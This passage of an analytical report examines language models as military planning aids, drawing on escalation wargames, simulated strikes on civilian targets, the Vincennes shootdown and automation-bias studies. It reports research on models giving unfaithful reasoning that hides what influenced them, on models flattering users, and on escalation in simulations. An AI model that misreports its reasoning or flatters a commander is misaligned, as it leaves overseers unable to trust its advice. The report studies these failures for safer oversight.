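Elbaum and Panter argue that users can control much of this behavior without technical skill. They repeated the neutral scenario from the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. One addition summarized research on escalation. Two others told the model to write private notes before it acted, one on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others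 and the other on ways to de-escalate.

| Version | Average escalation score per nation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Research summary added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Notes on balancing aims and risk | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The lowest temperature and the notes on de-escalation each cut violent escalation by more than 80 percent. With those notes, the model took no nuclear actions. In the original version, it took an average of 0.08 per nation, or about six across ten games of eight nations. Telling the model what to think about worked much better than giving it a summary of the research.

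These are large effects for very little work, and they weaken any claim that escalation is a fixed property of language models. However, the test is narrow, covering one model and ten runs per version. Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because it had little safety training, but such a model may also be easier to steer with an extra instruction. The crises still worsened over the 14 days in every version, though more slowly.

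The experiment also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that did nothing while a neighbor occupied its ports would score very well on escalation. A commander needs to know whether the milder advice would still accomplish the mission, which this experiment did not test.

If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, other wording of similar length could probably increase it. The president's priorities in the Taiwan Strait game seem to have done so by accident. Besides proofreading its standing prompt, a headquarters should therefore keep a dated record of the wording and name an officer to approve changes.

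Panda and Reddie object to the conclusions that people draw from games between models. They argue that these games provide data on language models but little evidence of how humans would behave in a war. They also suggest that the models escalate because they are trained on public text and so learn mostly from threats. The public literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts for private meetings.

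They acknowledge that nobody can be sure how a model weighs what it has learned. Still, the explanation fits the absence of concessions in Payne's games, and it suggests that strategists should write more about how to stop.

A commander who receives advice from a language model needs data on how language models behave. Payne's games could be useful for this even though, as Panda and Reddie rightly say, they do not predict how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would go. Their usefulness depends on whether a model behaves the same way when it advises a staff as when it plays a president in a game. Neither Payne's experiment nor the replies to it tested this.

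### Civilian targets in simulated campaigns

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested legal risk instead of escalation. Drinkall, of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapted the design by Rivera and colleagues to an air conflict between six unnamed nations and ran it with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model played 30 games of 14 turns, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. On every turn, a nation could take three actions from a list of 30, which included five attacks on purely civilian places and five on dual-use facilities.

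| Model | Games with at least one attack on a civilian target | Civilian attacks per game | Dual-use attacks per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

An attack on a purely civilian target violates the legal principle of distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. Attacks on dual-use targets can be lawful. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use attack an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three past cases for each type of target. The average per attack rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures are too rough to predict real casualties, but they rose over time for all three models.

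Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per game. Random choices would include about 42 attacks on civilian targets, but even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four. The models clearly avoided civilian targets most of the time, but they failed to do so every time, even though the targets were labeled as hospitals or residential areas and the list offered plenty of alternatives.

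Half of the 30 options were strikes of some kind, which Drinkall notes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison and says the results should not be read as predictions about models adapted for military use. The difference in civilian attacks was statistically significant only between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, and the region made no significant difference, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of theater in which to test it.

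Drinkall's experiment concerns a rather crude failure, in which a model recommends attacking a correctly labeled civilian target. A lawyer would stop a recommendation to attack a hospital if the file called it a hospital. Target validation has more trouble with buildings that the file describes wrongly, and the games included none. The games are most useful as a screening test. If a model picks a correctly labeled civilian target in a third of its games, a staff has little reason to trust it with ambiguous ones.

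Another way to screen models is to give them plainly unlawful orders and count how often they refuse. Drinkall considers refusals useful but insufficient, since a model that refuses a direct order to attack civilians might still choose such an attack late in a long campaign. Expected casualties rose over the course of his games, which supports this view. A fleet staff should therefore test a planning model through to the end of a simulated campaign, when the easy options are gone.

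### When runs disagree

The same model can give different advice on the same problem because its output is partly random. In the original version of Elbaum and Panter's experiment, scores per nation ranged from about 1 to 12, compared with about 1 to 5 at the lowest temperature. A staff that ran the original version only once might have seen either a calm or an alarming fortnight, and would have had no way to tell which was typical.

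Detecting rare failures takes many runs. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in about one game in six. A staff that ran ten games would have about a 16 percent chance of seeing no such attack, and it would need 17 games for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If a failure occurs in one game in a hundred, the same 95 percent chance requires about 300 games, which is practical if software reviews them but not if an officer has to read every one.

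Lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more alike without making them better. At a setting near zero, 20 runs that recommend the same plan provide little more evidence than one run, and a briefing that reports "20 out of 20" would mislead the commander. A staff could first use a higher temperature to see what other plans the model might produce, then a low one for the plan it presents, so that others can reproduce it.

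Rewording the problem can also change a model's answers, even at a low temperature. GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a scenario had a deadline, as did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the briefing included the president's priorities. To find such effects, a staff has to vary the briefing. It could remove the deadline, reorder the priorities or describe the enemy in more neutral terms, and then see which options move up or down in the ranking.

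### What this means for a naval commander

A strike-group commander has fewer options than the models in Payne's games, which could choose anything from surrender to nuclear war. Higher authorities set the mission and the rules of engagement, and the commander has a limited number of ships and has to explain any unusual decision to a superior. The 95 percent figures from those games are weak evidence of how often a naval planning aid would recommend something catastrophic, because most of the harmful options would not be available to it.

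Smaller decisions can still start a war. The Taiwan Strait game begins with a choice about whether to fire on militia boats, a decision a naval commander could face. Software can enforce some rules of engagement as fixed limits, such as a ban on entering certain waters, but a rule that depends on whether an approaching boat shows hostile intent requires someone to judge that intent. In such cases, a model's tendency to escalate could affect its advice without breaking any rule.

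Commanders can also ask their superiors for wider rules, and a staff might use a language model to draft the request. The model would then be writing the case for an option that the existing rules exclude. The superior would see a well-written request from a trusted staff and might not know how much of the argument came from the software. The staff should state in the request whether a model helped write it and what they would do if it were refused.

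The models' lack of concessions may matter more at sea than their nuclear threats. A commander often needs an option to withdraw, wait or give up an objective, and Nimitz's instruction before Midway was partly about when to decline battle. If a model never drafts such an option, the commander may not notice, because three aggressive plans can differ enough to look like a real choice. The simplest remedy is a standing rule that one option must include a concession. If the model drafts a weak one, the planners should write it themselves.

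Review by superiors is a safeguard only if it is independent. In the SODA design, Indo-Pacific Command and its subordinate headquarters would all use copies of the same system and pass approved plans to each other over the network. This would save days in a crisis, but a plan could also go through several headquarters without anyone testing it against enemy behavior that the original software had not generated. At least one headquarters should test the plan with a different model or with officers playing the enemy.

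## The USS Vincennes and the misreading of correct data

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was a fighter diving toward the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded it climbing the whole time. Human review is the usual safeguard against bad machine advice, but in this case the crew acted contrary to correct machine data.

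The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis combined radar tracks with other data, displayed them and controlled the ship's missiles. It did not advise the captain to fire and could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

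### Seven minutes

The crew had reason to expect an attack. In late June Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and US commanders had warned of possible attacks over the July 4 weekend. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and revised rules made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers headed toward them, obtained permission to engage and opened fire at 0643 Greenwich Mean Time. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later.

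| Time (GMT) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 900 feet | The track appears, and the crew labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | 7,000 feet | An officer suggests that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 0652 | about 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 0653 | 11,230 feet, rising to 12,000 | Reports that the aircraft is descending reach Rogers late in this minute |
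| 0654:05 | about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The first label came from a standing order covering every track from Iran. The identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights, but the airliner had taken off 27 minutes after its scheduled departure. He also queried its transponder, a radio device that replies with a code. Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. His indicator also briefly showed a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s in the ship's intelligence.

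Fogarty's team concluded that the Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had to move the indicator's search area by hand, and he had left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large display.

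When an officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft was commercial, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. By then Rogers's air-warfare adviser was telling the regional headquarters that an F-14 was approaching. The commander there agreed that the ship could engage the aircraft but told the crew to warn it first. The commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification.

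Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Meanwhile, a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When Rogers turned the firing key, he had known about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds.

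### What Rogers saw and what he heard

The large screens in front of Rogers could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console after the operator selected that aircraft. The read-out gave no rate of climb, so an operator had to look twice and compare the numbers. Rogers had selected the gunboats, and he habitually left the small read-outs to operators with more training on them.

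The mistaken label was therefore on a large screen, while the correct altitude was on small ones. The adviser's screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so Flight 655 could look off course even though it was about three miles from the center, well within the airway.

Rogers depended on what people told him over a crowded voice circuit. He heard that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was ignoring warnings and, near the end, that it was descending and speeding up. Meanwhile, other members of his crew were radioing the correct altitude to the aircraft, giving it in successive warnings as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet.

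### How a climb became a dive

The descent reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator, even though his read-out showed the altitude rising. He thought the officer in charge of the ship's air defense was weak. To make sure nobody forgot the aircraft, he called out updates in every gap on the circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and his opinions draw heavily on theirs. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment," in which a person already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would descend. The specialists added that stress and fatigue make such distortion more likely.

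This explanation is plausible, but Fogarty also gave a simpler one. The coordinator may have called out only the range, or confused it with the altitude. The range was falling from 15 miles toward 9, and a listener who expected altitudes in thousands of feet could have thought the aircraft was descending from 15,000 feet to 9,000.

Some of the testimony about a dive may also be false memory. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team matched one of these memories to a moment 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's conclusion, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached it independently.

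A reused track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. A British warship later transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One Vincennes operator selected that aircraft's track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. The ship's report after the shooting gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was flying at about 360. The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up 4474. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, and nothing in the timeline connects that operator to the descent reports.

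Expectation doesn't fully explain the air-warfare adviser's mistake either. The correct altitude was on the console in front of him, but he trusted his colleagues instead of reading it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, had similar data and judged the aircraft differently. Two of them took it for an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims, and their captain decided that it was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier, because the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not in a gunfight. But the comparison suggests that the data were good enough for a calmer crew to judge the aircraft correctly.

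### Whether the false reports mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive. He thought that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way as an F-14, and that an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked.

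The timeline does not resolve the disagreement. It places Rogers's decision in the last 30 seconds before 0654, and the first incorrect altitude reached him at about 0653:45. He may have decided before he heard it.

Crowe's argument has a weakness, however, because an airliner could easily have done everything he said Rogers could not discount. His list included that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, gave off no identifiable signals and did not answer. But the airfield also served civilian flights, the ship was a mile from the center of the airway, and the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress frequency. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. If so, it deserved more weight than most of the items on Crowe's list.

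### Position, conduct and design

Much of the case against the official explanation appears in the investigation itself. Fogarty recorded as fact that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight, but he did not discuss this in his opinions on the fight. He concentrated on what Rogers knew when he fired, which leaves out whether Rogers should have followed the gunboats to a place where he would have less than four minutes to judge whether an airliner was a threat. In Rogers's defense, the boats had fired on his helicopter, and he told his superiors that they were closing on his ship. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it.

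For the Gulf, Rogers had also moved his best air-defense officer to the adviser's position beside him, which left the ship's own air-defense post to someone with much less experience. Crist wrote that this in effect removed a double check on the reports. The recorded button presses support Crist's view. In the last minute or so, the less experienced officer repeatedly pressed the wrong button when the system prompted him to select a weapon, so he must have had little attention left for altitude.

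Even so, Fogarty found no negligence, and Crist and Crowe both considered the decision to fire reasonable. According to another copy of the Department of Defense investigation, the secretary of defense approved the findings and directed the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. By then, the crew's mistaken picture had also misled the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first account, which described a fast aircraft diving outside the airway.

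Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported early leaks from the inquiry that blamed the operators. *Machine Failing* (2024) does not deny that people made mistakes, but it places more of the responsibility on procurement officials and contractors, whose software development choices made such accidents more likely. This argument is compatible with the official finding that Aegis "performed as designed", because the design itself could be poorly suited to the job. After seeing a mock-up, Crowe himself asked for altitude trends on the large screen and a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

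### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

After the attack on the Stark and the loss of Flight 655, the Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers put teams through simulated air-defense problems, varying the workload and the ambiguity of the contacts. They recorded each member's actions and classified the errors. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes baseline tests in coastal peacekeeping scenarios, which indicated that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly. This supports the critics of the display, since experience alone was evidently not enough.

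The researchers built a prototype with six display modules that combined information officers would otherwise have had to assemble themselves. It was meant to support two kinds of reasoning. In recognition-primed reasoning, an experienced officer recognizes a familiar pattern and acts on it. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer builds an account of the evidence and checks whether all of it fits. Recognition-primed reasoning is fast, but it also led the Vincennes's crew to mistake an airliner for an attacking F-14. A display that supports only recognition could reinforce that mistake, so explanation-based reasoning matters more for catching it.

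The program also changed training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced trainer for shipboard use. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith outline a final phase that would combine training with the new displays. All of this work took place in simulators, where nobody's life is at risk, so it is better evidence about displays and teamwork than about the effects of fear.

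### The opposite mistake

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defense crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a system that wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats. Breaking Defense reports that 2 of 11 Patriot launches shot down friendly aircraft. It quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as calling an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system."

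Researchers disagree about the remedy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and conclude that doctrine and training affect how far crews defer to similar technology. *Machine Failing* attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors, which a better organizational culture in the Army would not have fixed. Both could be right, since better software would reduce misclassifications and better training would help crews catch those that remain.

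Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot accidents more likely. A human check adds safety only if the person has enough time, information from an independent source and a display that shows when sources conflict. Rogers had little time, and his large screen could not show him that the aircraft's altitude contradicted the reports. The crew of the Sides had independent information, but the investigators' timeline does not record their assessment reaching him.

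### Minutes and days

A fleet staff planning a campaign usually has days, so it can open the original records, call another headquarters or ask a fresh officer to look. If nobody does so, a wrong label in a plan can go unchecked for months, compared with about four minutes for the "F-14" label.

Decisions made under less time pressure also shaped what happened on the Vincennes. Commanders had sent the ship to confined waters with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week overhead. US ships there had too little current information about those flights, and too few radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to civilian controllers at the same time. The order to label every track from Iran "assumed enemy" also came from headquarters, and Crist had it corrected after the accident. If Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired even without the F-14 report, that order may have mattered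 more than any of the crew's misreadings.

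## Experiments on how officers weigh machine advice and explanations

People can accept or reject machine advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose an officer has to decide whether each of 100 contacts is hostile, with advice from a program that is correct on 90 of them.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (90 cases) | 72: correct use | 18: under-reliance |
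| Advice is wrong (10 cases) | 5: over-reliance | 5: correct rejection |

There are only two possible answers, so an officer who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The officer is therefore right 77 times, 72 by accepting good advice and 5 by rejecting bad advice. If the officer would have been right 75 times alone, the program has helped a little, but it would have been right 90 times without the officer. The officer rejected half of its 10 wrong answers but also a fifth of its 90 right ones. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone.

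Calibrated reliance means accepting advice more readily when it is more likely to be right. Accepting advice at a rate equal to the program's overall accuracy is not enough. If the program were right 90 times in 100, an officer who accepted 90 percent of its advice at random would be right only 82 times.

The score also treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are in war. In this example, the officer's review does more good than harm if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A commander could therefore reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers the program's accuracy.

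### The aircraft identification experiment

The largest experiment on this subject tested members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.

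In most rounds, the participant answered, received an opinion from an adviser and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

The researchers expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to match their trust to its reliability better. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant switched after advice from an AI.

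| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, and it suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more credulous. But the experiment compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. The switching measure also counts changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the decline among the most knowledgeable participants could reflect better calibration or stubbornness. Very few participants were experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

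Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers, so these results may not apply to trained watch officers.

### The same test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

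When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The figures were 3.9 and 9.0 percent as a share of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, whether the AI was right or wrong. The difference is large, although the cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Switching more often for a well-tested adviser was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right. A commander who hears that a planning tool has had "extensive testing" could be misled in the same way.

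Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice answers right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They were mostly men, attended one American academy and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The results on under-reliance are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to follow bad advice. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the AI was right or wrong at random and there were only two possible answers, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, leaving about 260 cadet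 trials. They count 516, which is roughly the total number of easier trials with an AI adviser. If they included all of those trials, they would have counted cadets as rejecting good advice even when their first answer was right, the AI agreed and they kept it.

The experiment could not test the other half of automation bias, which is people's tendency to miss what the machine does not flag. This matters to a planning staff too, because a generated plan can omit a danger without containing a false statement.

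### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko asked a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, to rate their trust in imagined military AI systems. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the system's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians it killed. This design, a conjoint experiment, separates the effect of each feature from the others. The table gives some of the results on a trust scale from 0 to 1.

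| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths mattered far more than any other factor in the table. Neither where the system operated (on land, in the air or in space) nor which other countries had adopted it made a meaningful difference.

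These officers knew how many people each system would kill and save before they rated it, which a commander approving a plan doesn't know. The survey also described the US Army using a new technology in a large war and didn't mention software that advises a staff. Lushenko argues that such attitudes probably carry over between tactics, campaign planning and strategy, which is plausible but needs its own test.

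What officers say about trusting AI can be a poor guide to their behavior. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Anyone who acted on that would rely too little on a very good system. But Lushenko had already reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve the use of systems they do not trust.

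The West Point results were similar. Cadets and the public had almost the same average score on the trust scale (0.61 and 0.59), but cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who would follow its advice. To find out whether its officers rely too much on a planning tool, a navy should give them some wrong advice in an exercise, because a questionnaire will not show this.

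### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

The largest study with military personnel concerns targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and asked participants to decide on strikes.

Shereshevsky (2026) summarizes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

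This is important evidence that soldiers don't simply approve whatever a machine suggests. However, refusing more strikes recommended by the machine than by human officers is under-reliance only if the machine's recommendations were as well founded. If the software was less reliable, the same caution would be good judgment.

People may also behave differently in an experiment than on a long shift. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports from Gaza that many operators approved AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such early reports are probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the over-reliance came from the commanders' policy, and training individual operators would not have corrected it.

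Distrust of machine advice also doesn't guarantee fewer strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the human-generated targets and only 10 percent of the AI-generated ones, they would approve 90 targets a year from the human process and 1,825 from the AI system.

There is less evidence on whole staffs. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that used language models to make staff wargaming faster, deeper and more rigorous. The DASH trials reported speed and the share of viable options. No public trial with a naval or joint staff appears to have measured how often the staff accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

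### Whether explanations improve decisions

The Israeli researchers conclude that explanations reduce aversion to AI and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the explanation consisted of three points of source data. That is a fairly modest addition to a display, so the result should interest display designers. But higher acceptance is an improvement only if people accept more correct advice without also accepting too much wrong advice.

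In the opening example, suppose that an explanation raises the officer's acceptance of right advice from 80 to 95 percent, and of wrong advice from 50 to 90 percent. The officer now makes the right decision about 87 times in 100 instead of 77, but also accepts nine wrong recommendations instead of five. Whether the explanation is an improvement depends on how much harm those four extra mistakes do.

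Civilian experiments suggest that explanations can lead people to trust AI advice too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was right. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review made users engage with the output and verify it independently.

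One design meant to reduce over-reliance asks people to decide before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs, which made people wait for the advice or ask for it, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation alone, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A navy that chose its planning software by user ratings could therefore pick a version that does less to prevent over-reliance.

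The aircraft experiments also required all participants to answer before seeing the machine's advice, and reminded them of that answer before they could switch. This may have kept over-reliance low. Planning software, by contrast, usually shows the machine's options before the staff has formed a view. A fleet staff could instead spend an hour sketching its own course of action before opening the generated ones. That would be practical in three days of planning, but not in an air-defense emergency.

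Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes another approach, in which software gives the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. This would suit the Navy's practice of comparing advantages and disadvantages, though a staff would have to read more. It also needs testing with planning staffs, because a weak list of objections could make an option look as if it had survived a serious challenge.

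### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A language model's fluent rationale may not describe what led to its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

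Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test is also narrow, because a hint in a quiz is easy to leave out. Still, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a monitor detected misbehavior more effectively by reading a model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and final answers. But a commander normally sees a short rationale in a briefing, which may leave out even more than the reasoning does.

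A staff can run its own version of Anthropic's test. Suppose a planning file includes an old email in which a previous commander praises the northern approach to a strait, and the model recommends that approach, citing fuel and weather. If the staff deletes the email, reruns the problem several times and mostly gets the southern approach, the email probably influenced the first recommendation even though the explanation didn't mention it.

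The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends that armed forces include reliability and monitorability standards in their purchases of such tools. A useful standard would include tests of how officers weigh the software's advice and explanations, since a vendor can easily meet a requirement that the software give some explanation for every recommendation.

### Advice that agrees with the commander

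Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. Developers use people's ratings of answers to train models, and the paper also found that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

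An adviser that tends to agree with the commander provides little information when it endorses a plan. Suppose a commander thinks a favored plan has an even chance of being sound. If an independent adviser endorses 90 percent of sound plans and 20 percent of unsound ones, its endorsement raises that chance to 82 percent. A sycophantic adviser's endorsement may read exactly the same, but if that adviser endorses 90 percent of sound plans and 80 percent of unsound ones, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

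Human staffs flatter commanders too, but a commander may know which officers do it. A commander's preference can also reach the software without the commander typing anything. A planner may paste in meeting notes that show which option the commander likes, or ask the model to "strengthen the case" for it. The commander may then mistake the favorable analysis for a second opinion.

The model needs the commander's intent to compare options, but staffs can give it only the purpose of the operation and leave out the commander's preferred way of carrying it out. They can also run the comparison twice, with notes that favor a different option each time. If the ranking changes to match the notes, the staff should not present it as independent advice.

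### What an explanation should contain

Some information helps a commander even if the model's explanation does not accurately describe its reasoning, because people can check that information against real-world evidence. Babick asks for the pattern behind a maintenance recommendation and the model's confidence in it, but a strike plan needs more information than that.

| Content | What the commander can do with it | Evidence from the military experiments |
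|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Ask an officer whether each one still holds | Not tested separately |
| Sources and their dates | Look up the original and see how old it is | Source data eliminated the gap in approvals between AI and human advice, but this does not show that decisions became more accurate. Dates were not tested separately |
| Rejected options | See what the software left out, and ask why | Not tested |
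| What would change the advice | Decide what to check or collect before approving | Not tested |
| How well the tool has been tested | Judge how much weight to give it | Cadets responded to this information, though it was uninformative in the experiment |

Talbert argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that AI can determine which options reach a commander. A faithful explanation of the recommended option doesn't solve this, because the software may have dropped the best plan earlier. The display could list the few rejected options that differ most from the recommended one, with the rule or score that excluded each. Listing them all would be useless if the software had considered thousands.

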